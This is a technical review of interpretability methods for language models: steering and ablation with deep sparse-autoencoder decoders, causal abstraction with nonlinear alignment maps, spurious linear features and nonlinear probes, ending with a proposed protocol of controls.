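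The better of two SAEs recovered all 22 features. But two of the matching SAE features were inactive on all 500 samples that contained the known feature, so removing them did nothing, even though their directions matched with a similarity above 0.999. In a deliberately worse SAE, 3 of 18 recovered features had this problem. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 77%, which comes from an earlier run. It counts 17 of all 22 matches, of which only one reached a similarity of 0.90.)

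All five of these inert matches have the same cause. The network stored some features in opposite pairs, one along a direction d and the other along −d. The SAE learned only one feature for each pair, and its ReLU lets that feature activate only on the d side. The comparison ignored sign, so it also counted d as a match for −d. A comparison that respected sign would have rejected all five matches. Although these SAE features were useless for ablating the missing known features, they were very effective for steering towards them. Forcing an SAE feature to negative values changed the output for the missing known feature 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the average other output.

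These numbers come from one artificial network with one training run per SAE. Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts and a looser similarity threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the matching features was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, but the check applies equally to deep autoencoders and only requires running the encoder on inputs that contain the concept and recording how often the matching feature is active.

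An active feature's effect can differ from what its activations suggest. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared two ways of predicting the effect of an intervention, using linear SAEs on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. One was a linear probe fitted to predict the log-probability of the correct answer from a feature's activation. The other was the gradient of that log-probability, which takes one backward pass per prompt. All the interventions kept the error term.

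When ablating a single feature had some effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did badly partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no effect for the many features that were active only on earlier tokens, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. In an example they chose afterwards, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

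The gradient becomes less reliable as edits grow. It predicted the effects of small steering steps almost exactly. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a feature's highest observed activation, it still correctly predicted the direction of the response for nearly all features. At five times that amount, the actual response differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

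Their method can be extended to deep decoders. If F is the model output of interest, an edit changes it by approximately

∇F(x) · (D(z′) − D(z))

This uses the exact change in the reconstruction and approximates only the later layers of the studied model. Using the feature's local effect instead would add a second approximation. In the steering example, if F depends only on the c component, with a gradient of 1, the predicted increase in F is 1.6 using the exact change and zero using the local effect.

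The analyst also has to make this prediction separately for each input and then average the results. With a linear decoder, steering adds the same vector on every input, so multiplying that vector by the average gradient gives the same answer. With a nonlinear decoder, the added vector can vary between inputs. Suppose an edit adds a on half of the inputs, where F has a gradient of 1 along c, and a + 2c on the other half, where that gradient is 0. The c component then has no effect on any input. But the average edit contains c and the average gradient along c is 0.5, so multiplying the averages wrongly predicts that the c component causes a change of 0.5.

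### Codes outside the training data

A linear decoder applies the same linear map to every code, whether or not the code resembles the training codes. Training determines a deep decoder's output only near the training codes, and an edit can easily move a code outside that range. The tests below follow from how autoencoders work, not from published experiments on deep decoders.

Editing can create codes that the encoder never produces. An analyst may raise a feature far above its usual values, or activate a 129th feature when a top-k step allows only 128. Bal's steering used negative values, which a ReLU encoder cannot produce. It worked because a linear decoder turns a value of −1 into −d. A decoder that computes ReLU(z)d matches the linear decoder for every positive value but outputs zero at −1, so the same steering would fail.

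To detect such codes, the analyst can compare the edited code with a large sample of real ones, looking at each feature's range and the number of active features. For a standard encoder, there is also an exact test. Some activation x produces the code z′ if

(Ex + e)ᵢ = z′ᵢ for every active feature, and (Ex + e)ᵢ ≤ 0 for every inactive one

With a top-k step, the inactive features only have to stay below the smallest active one. These conditions are linear, so a linear programming solver can determine whether such an x exists. With a deep encoder, the analyst can only search for one, and failing to find it doesn't prove that none exists. Even if such an x exists, there may be no text for which the studied model has that activation.

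Other edits combine feature values that are each normal on their own but never occurred together in training. Suppose z₁ + z₂ never exceeds 1 in the training codes. Then the decoders z₁a + z₂b and z₁a + z₂b + 2·ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1)c give identical reconstructions on every training code, but they differ by 2c at the code (1, 1). Linear decoders can't differ in this way, because their outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine their output at (1, 1).

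Guo and colleagues prove that the studied model's outputs on a set of activations do not determine how it responds to an edit in a direction along which those activations never vary. In their data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. However, they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and activations from eleven prompts can vary in at most ten dimensions, so this finding does not show that the edits were unusual for ordinary text.

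Ablation, like steering, can create unseen combinations of features. If "poodle" is active only when "dog" is, removing "dog" and keeping "poodle" gives the decoder a code it has never reconstructed. Abraham's 24,576 features form about 302 million pairs, and a code with 128 active features contains only 8,128 of them, so many pairs may rarely or never occur. The analyst can count how often the edited feature has occurred with each of the other active features, and how often those features have occurred without it.

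A more direct test is to freeze the encoder and train several decoders on the same codes, each starting from different random weights. If their outputs match on real held-out codes but their values of D(z′) − D(z) differ, the effect of the edit depends on the starting weights. Matching values are weaker evidence that the effect is correct, because decoders of the same design may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

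The edited activation may also encode to a different code from the one the analyst set. Suppose the encoder has a third feature that computes ReLU(c·x − 1), and the analyst again raises feature 1 at (0.4, 0.4). The new activation contains 1.6c, so encoding it turns feature 3 on at 0.6, although the analyst meant to change only feature 1. Adding the fixed direction a would have left feature 3 off. With a top-k step, the newly active feature might also push another one out of the code.

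An analyst can test an edit by encoding x′ and comparing the result with z′. A useful measure is the total change in features the analyst did not intend to edit, divided by the size of the intended edit. If the analyst adds the difference between reconstructions to x, any mismatch comes from the edit, because without one the activation is still x and encodes to z. If the analyst instead replaces x with a reconstruction, the result may not encode to z even without an edit.

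Linear decoders can fail this test too, if the directions of different features overlap. A mismatch can also be correct. If feature 3 stands for the Starbucks brand, it should become active when star and coffee combine. But the analyst should then say that the intervention also changed the brand feature, and not credit the whole effect to "star".

### PolySAE's steering test

Steering with features from a nonlinear decoder has been tried only in a limited form. Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 concepts that each combine two PolySAE features, such as "Canada" and "oil" for the Keystone pipeline. For each concept, they added the two features' directions together and inserted

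α(dᵢ + dⱼ)

into the activation at layer 8 and at every token, where α sets the strength. They wrote 12 neutral prompts per concept, which gave 324 pairs of prompt and concept. The outcome was the rank of the target word among all possible next tokens, with lower ranks being better.

Compared with no steering, steering with PolySAE's directions improved the rank in 230 of the 324 pairs (71.0%), worsened it in 3 and left it unchanged in 91. Averaged over prompts, the rank improved for all 27 concepts. PolySAE's directions also beat those of a standard SAE for 21 of the 27, with an average improvement of 41.5 places.

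However, the directions dᵢ and dⱼ come only from the linear term of PolySAE's decoder. The researchers did not edit a code and decode it, so the products of features played no part in the steering. In the Starbucks example, where the decoder turns (z₁, z₂) into (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂), their method corresponds to adding (1, 1, 0). Raising both features from 0 to 1 and decoding would add (1, 1, 1), which includes the brand component that their edit leaves out. In the abstract, the researchers attribute the steering to "learned interaction directions", but the experiment shows at most that training with a polynomial decoder produced better linear directions.

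That narrower conclusion is also uncertain. Koromilas and colleagues took the concepts from their own examples of PolySAE's interactions, which favours PolySAE. They also report that the standard SAE's directions often left the output unchanged, which could happen if those vectors were shorter. In a second comparison, which does not depend on vector length, they estimated a reference direction for each concept by subtracting the average activation of 20 sentences without the concept from that of 20 sentences with it. PolySAE's summed directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.372 with the reference, compared with 0.311 for the standard SAE. PolySAE was closer for 11 concepts, the standard SAE was closer for 2, and 14 were tied. PolySAE's advantage in direction therefore seems real but modest.

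Whether an individual output counts as a success is also open to interpretation. When prompted for a controversial cross-border pipeline, the model steered with PolySAE wrote "Keystone XL", and the one steered with the standard SAE wrote "Trans Mountain pipeline". The second answer counts as a miss, although Trans Mountain is also a Canadian oil pipeline and fits "Canada" and "oil" about as well.

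A direct test of the nonlinear decoder would compare three edits of equal norm on the same prompts: the summed linear directions, the full difference D(z′) − D(z), and the pair's interaction vector alone. Raising two features through the full decoder also changes their products with every other active feature, so adding only the interaction vector would test most clearly whether the pair's product term represents the compound.

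### Ablating deep features

The main question for deep decoders is still whether ablating their features would change GPT-2's behaviour in predictable ways, which Abraham left open in his post. He thinks the instinctive answer is no, but suggests that the features' interpretability casts doubt on it. He argues that linear features in the autoencoder's hidden layers may be as easy to reason about as those in GPT-2's activations, and that if so, ablations should have predictable effects. No later published experiment appears to have tested this.

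The naming scores alone do not support this argument, since they test only the encoder. Whether ablation works depends on how strongly the features interact in the decoder on ordinary inputs.

An experiment could measure how predictable a feature's effects are without naming the feature. The analyst would take a few hundred features, remove each one on half of the inputs that activate it, and average the resulting changes in the model's next-token scores. The analyst would then measure how well this average predicts the changes on the other half, and compare the result with that of a standard SAE with about the same number of weights. The two sets of features should be about equally active, and removing them should change the activation by about the same amount, since larger edits are easier to detect.

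If the deep features turned out to be less predictable, the cause could be either the decoder or the later layers of GPT-2. Measuring the cosine similarity between the changes D(z′) − D(z), as suggested earlier for steering, would distinguish the two. If the similarity is high, the variation comes from GPT-2, and a linear decoder would probably not remove it.

### A learned nonlinear edit

One study, which did not use an autoencoder, suggests that an edit that adapts to the activation can succeed where fixed directions fail. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B on 1,273 medical exam questions and targeted a failure called overthinking, in which the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but gets it wrong in another long answer. A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other failures with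 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type.

Liu tried 29 settings of linear steering, with directions from average differences and probe weights, at various strengths and layers. None reliably improved accuracy. The edits changed 38–56% of the answers in the conditions that Liu examined more closely, so they were not too weak. The same code could also make the model refuse more requests. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so correct answers may also depend on that direction.

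Liu then trained a small network f to edit the activation h at one layer:

h′ = h + f(h)

The network compresses the 4,096 entries of h to 64 hidden units, applies a nonlinearity and expands them again. Liu trained it to move activations from overthinking answers towards the average activation of correct answers, and to leave activations from correct answers mostly unchanged. The training set was 3,200 activations from other questions. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). The edit corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong.

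This evidence is preliminary. Accuracy without any edit ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% across runs, a wider spread than the improvement. Liu compared the edited answers with a paired unedited run, but comparing two unedited runs would show how many answers change by chance. The p-value of 0.025 would also not remain significant after correction for all 30 settings. Liu argues that no correction is needed because the learned edit is a separate kind of method.

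The learned edit could have worked by making better use of what the model already represents, or by adding a computation of its own. It is unlikely to have added medical knowledge, because its training target was the same average activation for every question and contained no information about which option was right. The model also had some unused ability, since taking the most common of ten answers raised its accuracy to 72.7%. But f, which is outside the model, computes how to change each activation based on its current state. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model has a feature for correct reasoning that an analyst could simply amplify.

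It also doesn't show that the nonlinearity was necessary. The learned edit differs from the 29 settings in adapting continuously to each activation, which a linear map can do as well. For example, if m is the average activation of correct answers, the edit

h′ = h + ½(m − h)

moves every activation halfway towards m, by a different vector each time. A better control would be to train f again with the same 64 hidden units but without the nonlinearity.

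When an analyst edits a feature, a deep decoder can turn the same change in the code into a different vector for each input. The decoder learns to reconstruct activations, not to improve answers, which limits its opportunity to learn a correction of its own. Still, if raising a feature improves the model's answers, the analyst should also try adding the average edit to every input, scaled to the same length as the original edit. If that works equally well, the feature has a useful fixed direction. If it doesn't, the improvement depends on how the decoder adapts the edit to each input.

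## Testing whether the nonlinear map does the work itself

Analysts usually conclude that a model uses a feature when editing that feature changes the model's answer as predicted. A nonlinear decoder complicates this inference because the edit passes through the decoder, which can do computations of its own and may therefore cause part of the change. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in work on causal abstraction, which uses a different kind of nonlinear map.

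### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a hypothesised algorithm. The researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a small algorithm. It takes four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1, and computes

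- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on a base input but gives one intermediate variable the value it has on a source input. The base (1, 1, 0, 1) has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so the answer C is 0. The source (0, 1, 1, 1) has B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, so its answer is also 0. If the base run uses the source's B₁, both variables are 0 and the answer becomes 1.

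Geiger and colleagues also hand-build a network that carries out this algorithm. Its first layer computes ReLU(A₁ − A₂), ReLU(A₂ − A₁), ReLU(A₃ − A₄) and ReLU(A₄ − A₃). The first two units are both zero exactly when A₁ = A₂, so together they represent B₁. The layer's values are (0, 0, 0, 1) for the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) for the source. Copying the first two values from the source gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which represents both pairs as unequal, so the later layers change the answer to 1, as in the algorithm.

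Trained networks seldom keep a variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns an activation into new coordinates, some of which represent B₁. To swap B₁, they apply φ to both activations, copy those coordinates from source to base, and apply the inverse:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the B₁ coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

The network then continues from h′. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the answers agree, and researchers then measure IIA on input pairs not used in training. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation of the activations was enough to find the B₁ and B₂ algorithm in a network trained on this kind of task.

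### A map that performs the last step

A nonlinear map can score perfectly on a network that works differently from the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes D₁, which equals B₁, computes the final answer D₂ directly from all four inputs, and then copies D₂ to its output. No part of this circuit compares A₃ with A₄ separately.

Let the alignment map turn (D₁, D₂) into (D₁, E), where E is 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. E then always equals B₂, so the new coordinates match the algorithm's two variables. For the same base and source as before, the map turns the base's D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0 into (1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with the source's D₁, which is 0, gives (0, 0). The inverse map sets D₂ to 1 because the two coordinates are equal, and the circuit copies this 1 to its output.

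The answer is correct, as it would be for every other swap. But the inverse map compared B₁ and B₂, and the circuit only copied the result. A linear map could not have done this, because no linear function of D₁ and D₂ indicates whether they are equal.

### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a match is always possible under broad conditions. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, they can match any algorithm perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

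- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable in the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

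They also prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the second assumption. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly any token.

The proof essentially builds a lookup table. The small algorithm has 16 possible inputs, which we can number by reading each as binary, so the base (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and the source (0, 1, 1, 1) is 7. Suppose the map gives every activation two coordinates, both equal to its input's number. The base becomes (13, 13) and the source becomes (7, 7). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (7, 13).

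No input produces the code (7, 13), so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation. The code also identifies both inputs. Input 7 has B₁ = 0 and input 13 has B₂ = 0, so the answer should be 1, and the inverse map sends the code to an activation for which the network answers 1. Doing the same for all 240 recombined codes makes every swap succeed. A small enough change to an activation leaves the answer the same, so infinitely many activations lead to each answer and there are always enough unused ones.

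The network contributes only different activations for different inputs and at least one activation for each answer, while the table contains the entire algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting, and it is much like the one-feature autoencoder that numbers its training activations. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a map, or that a trained map will work on new inputs.

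The dilemma in their title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, but those who allow any map can find whatever they look for. For maps between these extremes, there is no principled way to decide how much added complexity a higher IIA justifies.

### Alignment maps on random networks

Sutter and colleagues used a larger version of the same task, called hierarchical equality, to test whether training finds such maps in practice. Each of the four inputs is a vector of four numbers, and the network has three layers of 16 units. After training, it answered more than 99% of questions correctly. They compared rotations with a nonlinear map, a reversible neural network of ten layers.

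With rotations, IIA for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ dropped substantially in the third layer, but with the nonlinear map it was close to perfect in all three layers. An analyst who used only rotations might conclude that the network represents the two comparisons in its earlier layers, but the results with the nonlinear map don't support that conclusion.

Sutter and colleagues then tested networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing on this yes-or-no question. But when the algorithm's only intermediate variable was a copy of the first vector, IIA stayed around 50% with every map, even on trained networks. They suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, because the activations do seem to identify the first vector.

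The results on language models were more extreme. In indirect object identification, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest sizes learn the task. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models were harder to align after training than before.

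An invertible map leaves an activation unchanged if nothing is swapped, so these random models still fail at the task in ordinary runs and give the right answer only after a swap. Using the same input as base and source would therefore expose the problem.

The researchers also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It starts to solve the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
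|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Near-perfect apart from a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Imperfect at first, eventually perfect |
| Linear | Rises along with the model's own accuracy and is close to perfect at the end |

The smallest map that succeeds gets smaller as the model learns, so its size can be used to distinguish a trained model from a random one, while the eight-layer map's results cannot. This suggests that the trained model performs some of the computation that the map has to perform for a random one. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to treat the close match between the linear map's IIA and the model's accuracy as support for linear representation, but they say they cannot justify this formally. The linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy,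 so even this map may have learned part of the task itself.

These maps worked on sentence pairs they had not been trained on. But when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names absent from training, IIA was low. The maps had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than a general rule for the order of names.

### What carries over to a decoder

The theorem does not apply directly to deep decoders, partly because an alignment map has to be invertible and an SAE's decoder does not. More importantly, the lookup table depends on the alignment map being trained to produce correct answers after swaps. An SAE decoder is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately, so nothing in its training pushes its outputs for edited codes towards the activations that lead to the right answers. Successful swaps with such a decoder are therefore better evidence about the model than successful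 swaps with an alignment map.

This advantage shrinks if the analyst uses intervention results to choose the features. Suppose a dictionary has 24,576 features, as Abraham's does, and none of them has a systematic effect on a yes-or-no answer. If each edit has an even chance of producing the predicted answer, a given feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding on ten inputs out of ten. About 24 features would then pass by chance. The advantage disappears if the decoder's training loss includes the model's answers after edits.

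A decoder can also do some of the model's work without any reward for correct answers. Suppose that at some layer, the activation consists of A₁, A₂ and the result of their comparison, B₁, and that later layers use only B₁. A sparse code with just two features, for A₁ and A₂, is enough if the decoder is

x̂ = (z₁, z₂, 1 − z₁ − z₂ + 2·ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1))

because the last coordinate is 1 when both features are 0 or both are 1, and 0 when they differ. The reconstruction is perfect. If the analyst changes z₁ from 1 to 0 in the code (1, 1), the reconstruction changes from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 0), and the model's answer can change with it.

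The model has already made the comparison and does not use A₁ from this layer on. But the decoder repeated the comparison with the edited value, so the analyst might wrongly conclude that the model still uses A₁ here. A linear decoder would need a separate feature for B₁, so changing the A₁ feature would give (0, 1, 1) and leave the answer unchanged. Both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly, but only the linear one gives the right result for this layer.

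### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion that, if researchers allow any invertible map, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They are willing to keep this broad notion of implementation because the map gives a researcher control over the network, at least in principle. But they argue that such an implementation doesn't necessarily explain the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on untested inputs.

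They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child does this by carrying out the algorithm above, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the algorithm describes the child's ability too broadly. The alignment maps that failed on new names fail this kind of test too.

But generalisation alone cannot show that the network, rather than the map, does the computation. The map that turned D₂ into E uses one simple rule, so it succeeds on all 16 inputs whatever the split between training and test sets. A new type of input, such as the arrows, would be a harder test, because the circuit that computes D₂ directly might process it differently.

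Geiger and colleagues expect the acceptable class of maps to vary with the system and the task, and don't propose a single one. They see some reason to prefer linear maps, because later layers can easily use linearly readable information. They also know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly.

### Spurious features with linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a model into one coordinate. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. Swapping that coordinate makes it look as if the property controls the output.

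Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and later layers ignore it. The second, p, makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. A sentence about a man has the activation (−1, −1) and one about a woman has (1, −1), so both get a singular verb. The linear map

φ(g, p) = (g + p, g)

turns them into (−2, −1) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the woman's code to the man's gives (0, −1), which the inverse map turns back into g = −1 and p = 1. The verb becomes plural. The swap seems to show that the model makes verbs plural for feminine subjects, a rule it does not have.

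Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make such a connection whenever both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, they found a map that made a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. This map, a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates, worked better than rotations alone.

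The researchers found the same problem with a more plausible rule. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a variable that records whether to carry a one. If it does, replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find such a variable using rotations, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well.

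Three results suggest that it was spurious. First, inputs with and without a carry were separated along one direction, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For subject-verb number agreement, by contrast, the inputs lay in the regions that matched their own outputs. Second, the researchers could also connect the carry to changes other than ten in the answer. Third, removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy after removing random subspaces was 99.12% ± 0.13, so the drop is slightly larger than expected by chance. But 45 of the 100 pairs of final digits require a carry, so losing the carry completely should lower accuracy by far more than 0.3 points. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the loss.

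They speculate that an SAE could likewise merge two unrelated directions into one feature. Patching feature i adds a multiple of its decoder direction dᵢ, and the encoder vector eᵢ determines the size of that multiple. The two vectors can differ, so a feature could respond to gender but add the direction for plural verbs. With a linear decoder, reconstruction training makes this unlikely, because adding the plural direction for every feminine subject would increase the error unless feminine subjects and plural verbs usually occur together in the training text. With a deep decoder, training does not protect against this for codes that only an edit produces.

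### Readouts for steerable tasks

Flexible readouts raise the same question as flexible decoders, and *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how to check them. The study compared what one can read from a model's activations with what one can make the model do by steering it. It used 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, on six versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, for a total of 72 combinations of task and model.

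To steer, Nadaf subtracted the average activation on prompts without examples from that on prompts with examples of the task. Adding the resulting function vector to an activation often makes the model perform the task. Nadaf then tried increasingly flexible readouts on activations without the function vector:

- The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate activation, with no training.
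- The tuned lens first rescales and shifts each entry of the activation.
- A nonlinear probe predicts the answer through a hidden layer of 1,024 units.

A readout counted as successful if the right token was among its top ten for more than 10% of inputs. The nonlinear probe also had to beat an identical probe trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. Both probes were tested on inputs held out from training.

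| Simplest readout that succeeds | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Nonlinear probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

The split could be off by one, because Nadaf counts first letters on the instruction-tuned Llama model both as a success for the tuned lens and as one of the five cases for the nonlinear probe.

The nonlinear probe succeeded most clearly on first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model. It had the right letter in its top ten for 91% of inputs, compared with 35% for the shuffled-label probe and 8% for the logit lens. Steering succeeded every time. The activations evidently contained the information in a form that the model's output matrix cannot decode.

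Shuffled labels also prevented six false positives. On the task of naming an object's colour, the nonlinear probe scored between 82% and 88% on all six models, but the shuffled-label probe scored between 88% and 99%. Few colours are common, so a probe can do well by always listing the most frequent ones.

The five combinations that no readout could decode are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of them involve object colours, where the shuffled-label probe scores so high that even a perfect probe could barely beat it, so the test cannot determine whether the information is there. The readouts also used activations without steering, and the function vector may cause the model to compute an answer that it doesn't compute without steering. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, for example, adding the function vector raised the logit lens's success on object colours from 1% to 92%.

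Nadaf's probes are readouts, not decoders, but their results show that a flexible map's score means little without an equally flexible control.

### A protocol for deep decoders

The protocol below combines these controls. To use it, the analyst needs a hypothesis about which variable a feature represents and how swapping it should change the model's answers. Nobody appears to have run all of them on a deep decoder.

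1. Choose the features on one set of inputs and fix the size of the edits before testing. Use some inputs as both base and source, to check that the model solves the task when nothing changes.
2. Train the same autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights, as for the baseline used for naming scores, and repeat the search for features and the swaps.
3. Shuffle the variable's values across inputs, keeping their proportions, and repeat the search on the trained model. In the small algorithm, each input would get a random but fixed value of B₁, and the predicted answers would change accordingly.
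4. Repeat the test with decoders of increasing size, from linear to several hidden layers, on both the trained model and the random one.
5. Test on held-out interventions. Hold out whole words, names or topics, because a random division of sentences leaves the same names in both sets. Also hold out some combinations of features.
6. Compare the deep decoder with a linear one that has about the same number of weights. The linear dictionary will have more features, so search the same number of candidates in each.
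7. Remove the features and measure how much the model's ordinary performance on the task suffers.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Swaps succeed as often on the random model | The autoencoder or the search produces the answers, and the test reveals nothing about what the model learned. |
| Swaps succeed as often with shuffled values | The search can fit any variable, so the hypothesis has no support. |
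| A smaller decoder is enough on the trained model than on the random one | The trained model probably does part of the computation. |
| Swaps succeed only with familiar words | The method has learned particular items instead of a general variable. |
| The linear decoder does equally well | The hypothesis does not require a nonlinear decoder. |
| Removing the features barely affects the task | The features can control the answer, but the model may not normally use them. |

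The control with random weights is less demanding for a decoder trained only to reconstruct than for an alignment map. Such a decoder is not trained to make a random model answer correctly, so a failure to do so is expected and provides little support for the hypothesis, although success would be strong evidence against it.

Results are hardest to interpret when the deep decoder passes every control and the linear decoder fails. The deep decoder may have found a better feature, or it may be repeating a computation that the model has already finished, as in the example with A₁, A₂ and B₁. A decoder that repeats the computation would also succeed on new inputs, because its comparison is correct for all of them.

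To distinguish these possibilities, the analyst can split the edit into the part along the linear decoder's direction and the remainder. In that example, setting z₁ to 0 changes the reconstruction by (−1, 0, −1). The linear decoder's direction for A₁ is (1, 0, 0), so the first part is (−1, 0, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0, −1). Inserting the remainder alone changes the model's answer, but inserting the first part alone does not. If the linear dictionary also has a feature for B₁ whose removal has the same effect, the model had already made the comparison before this layer, and the analyst should attribute the change in the answer to B₁.
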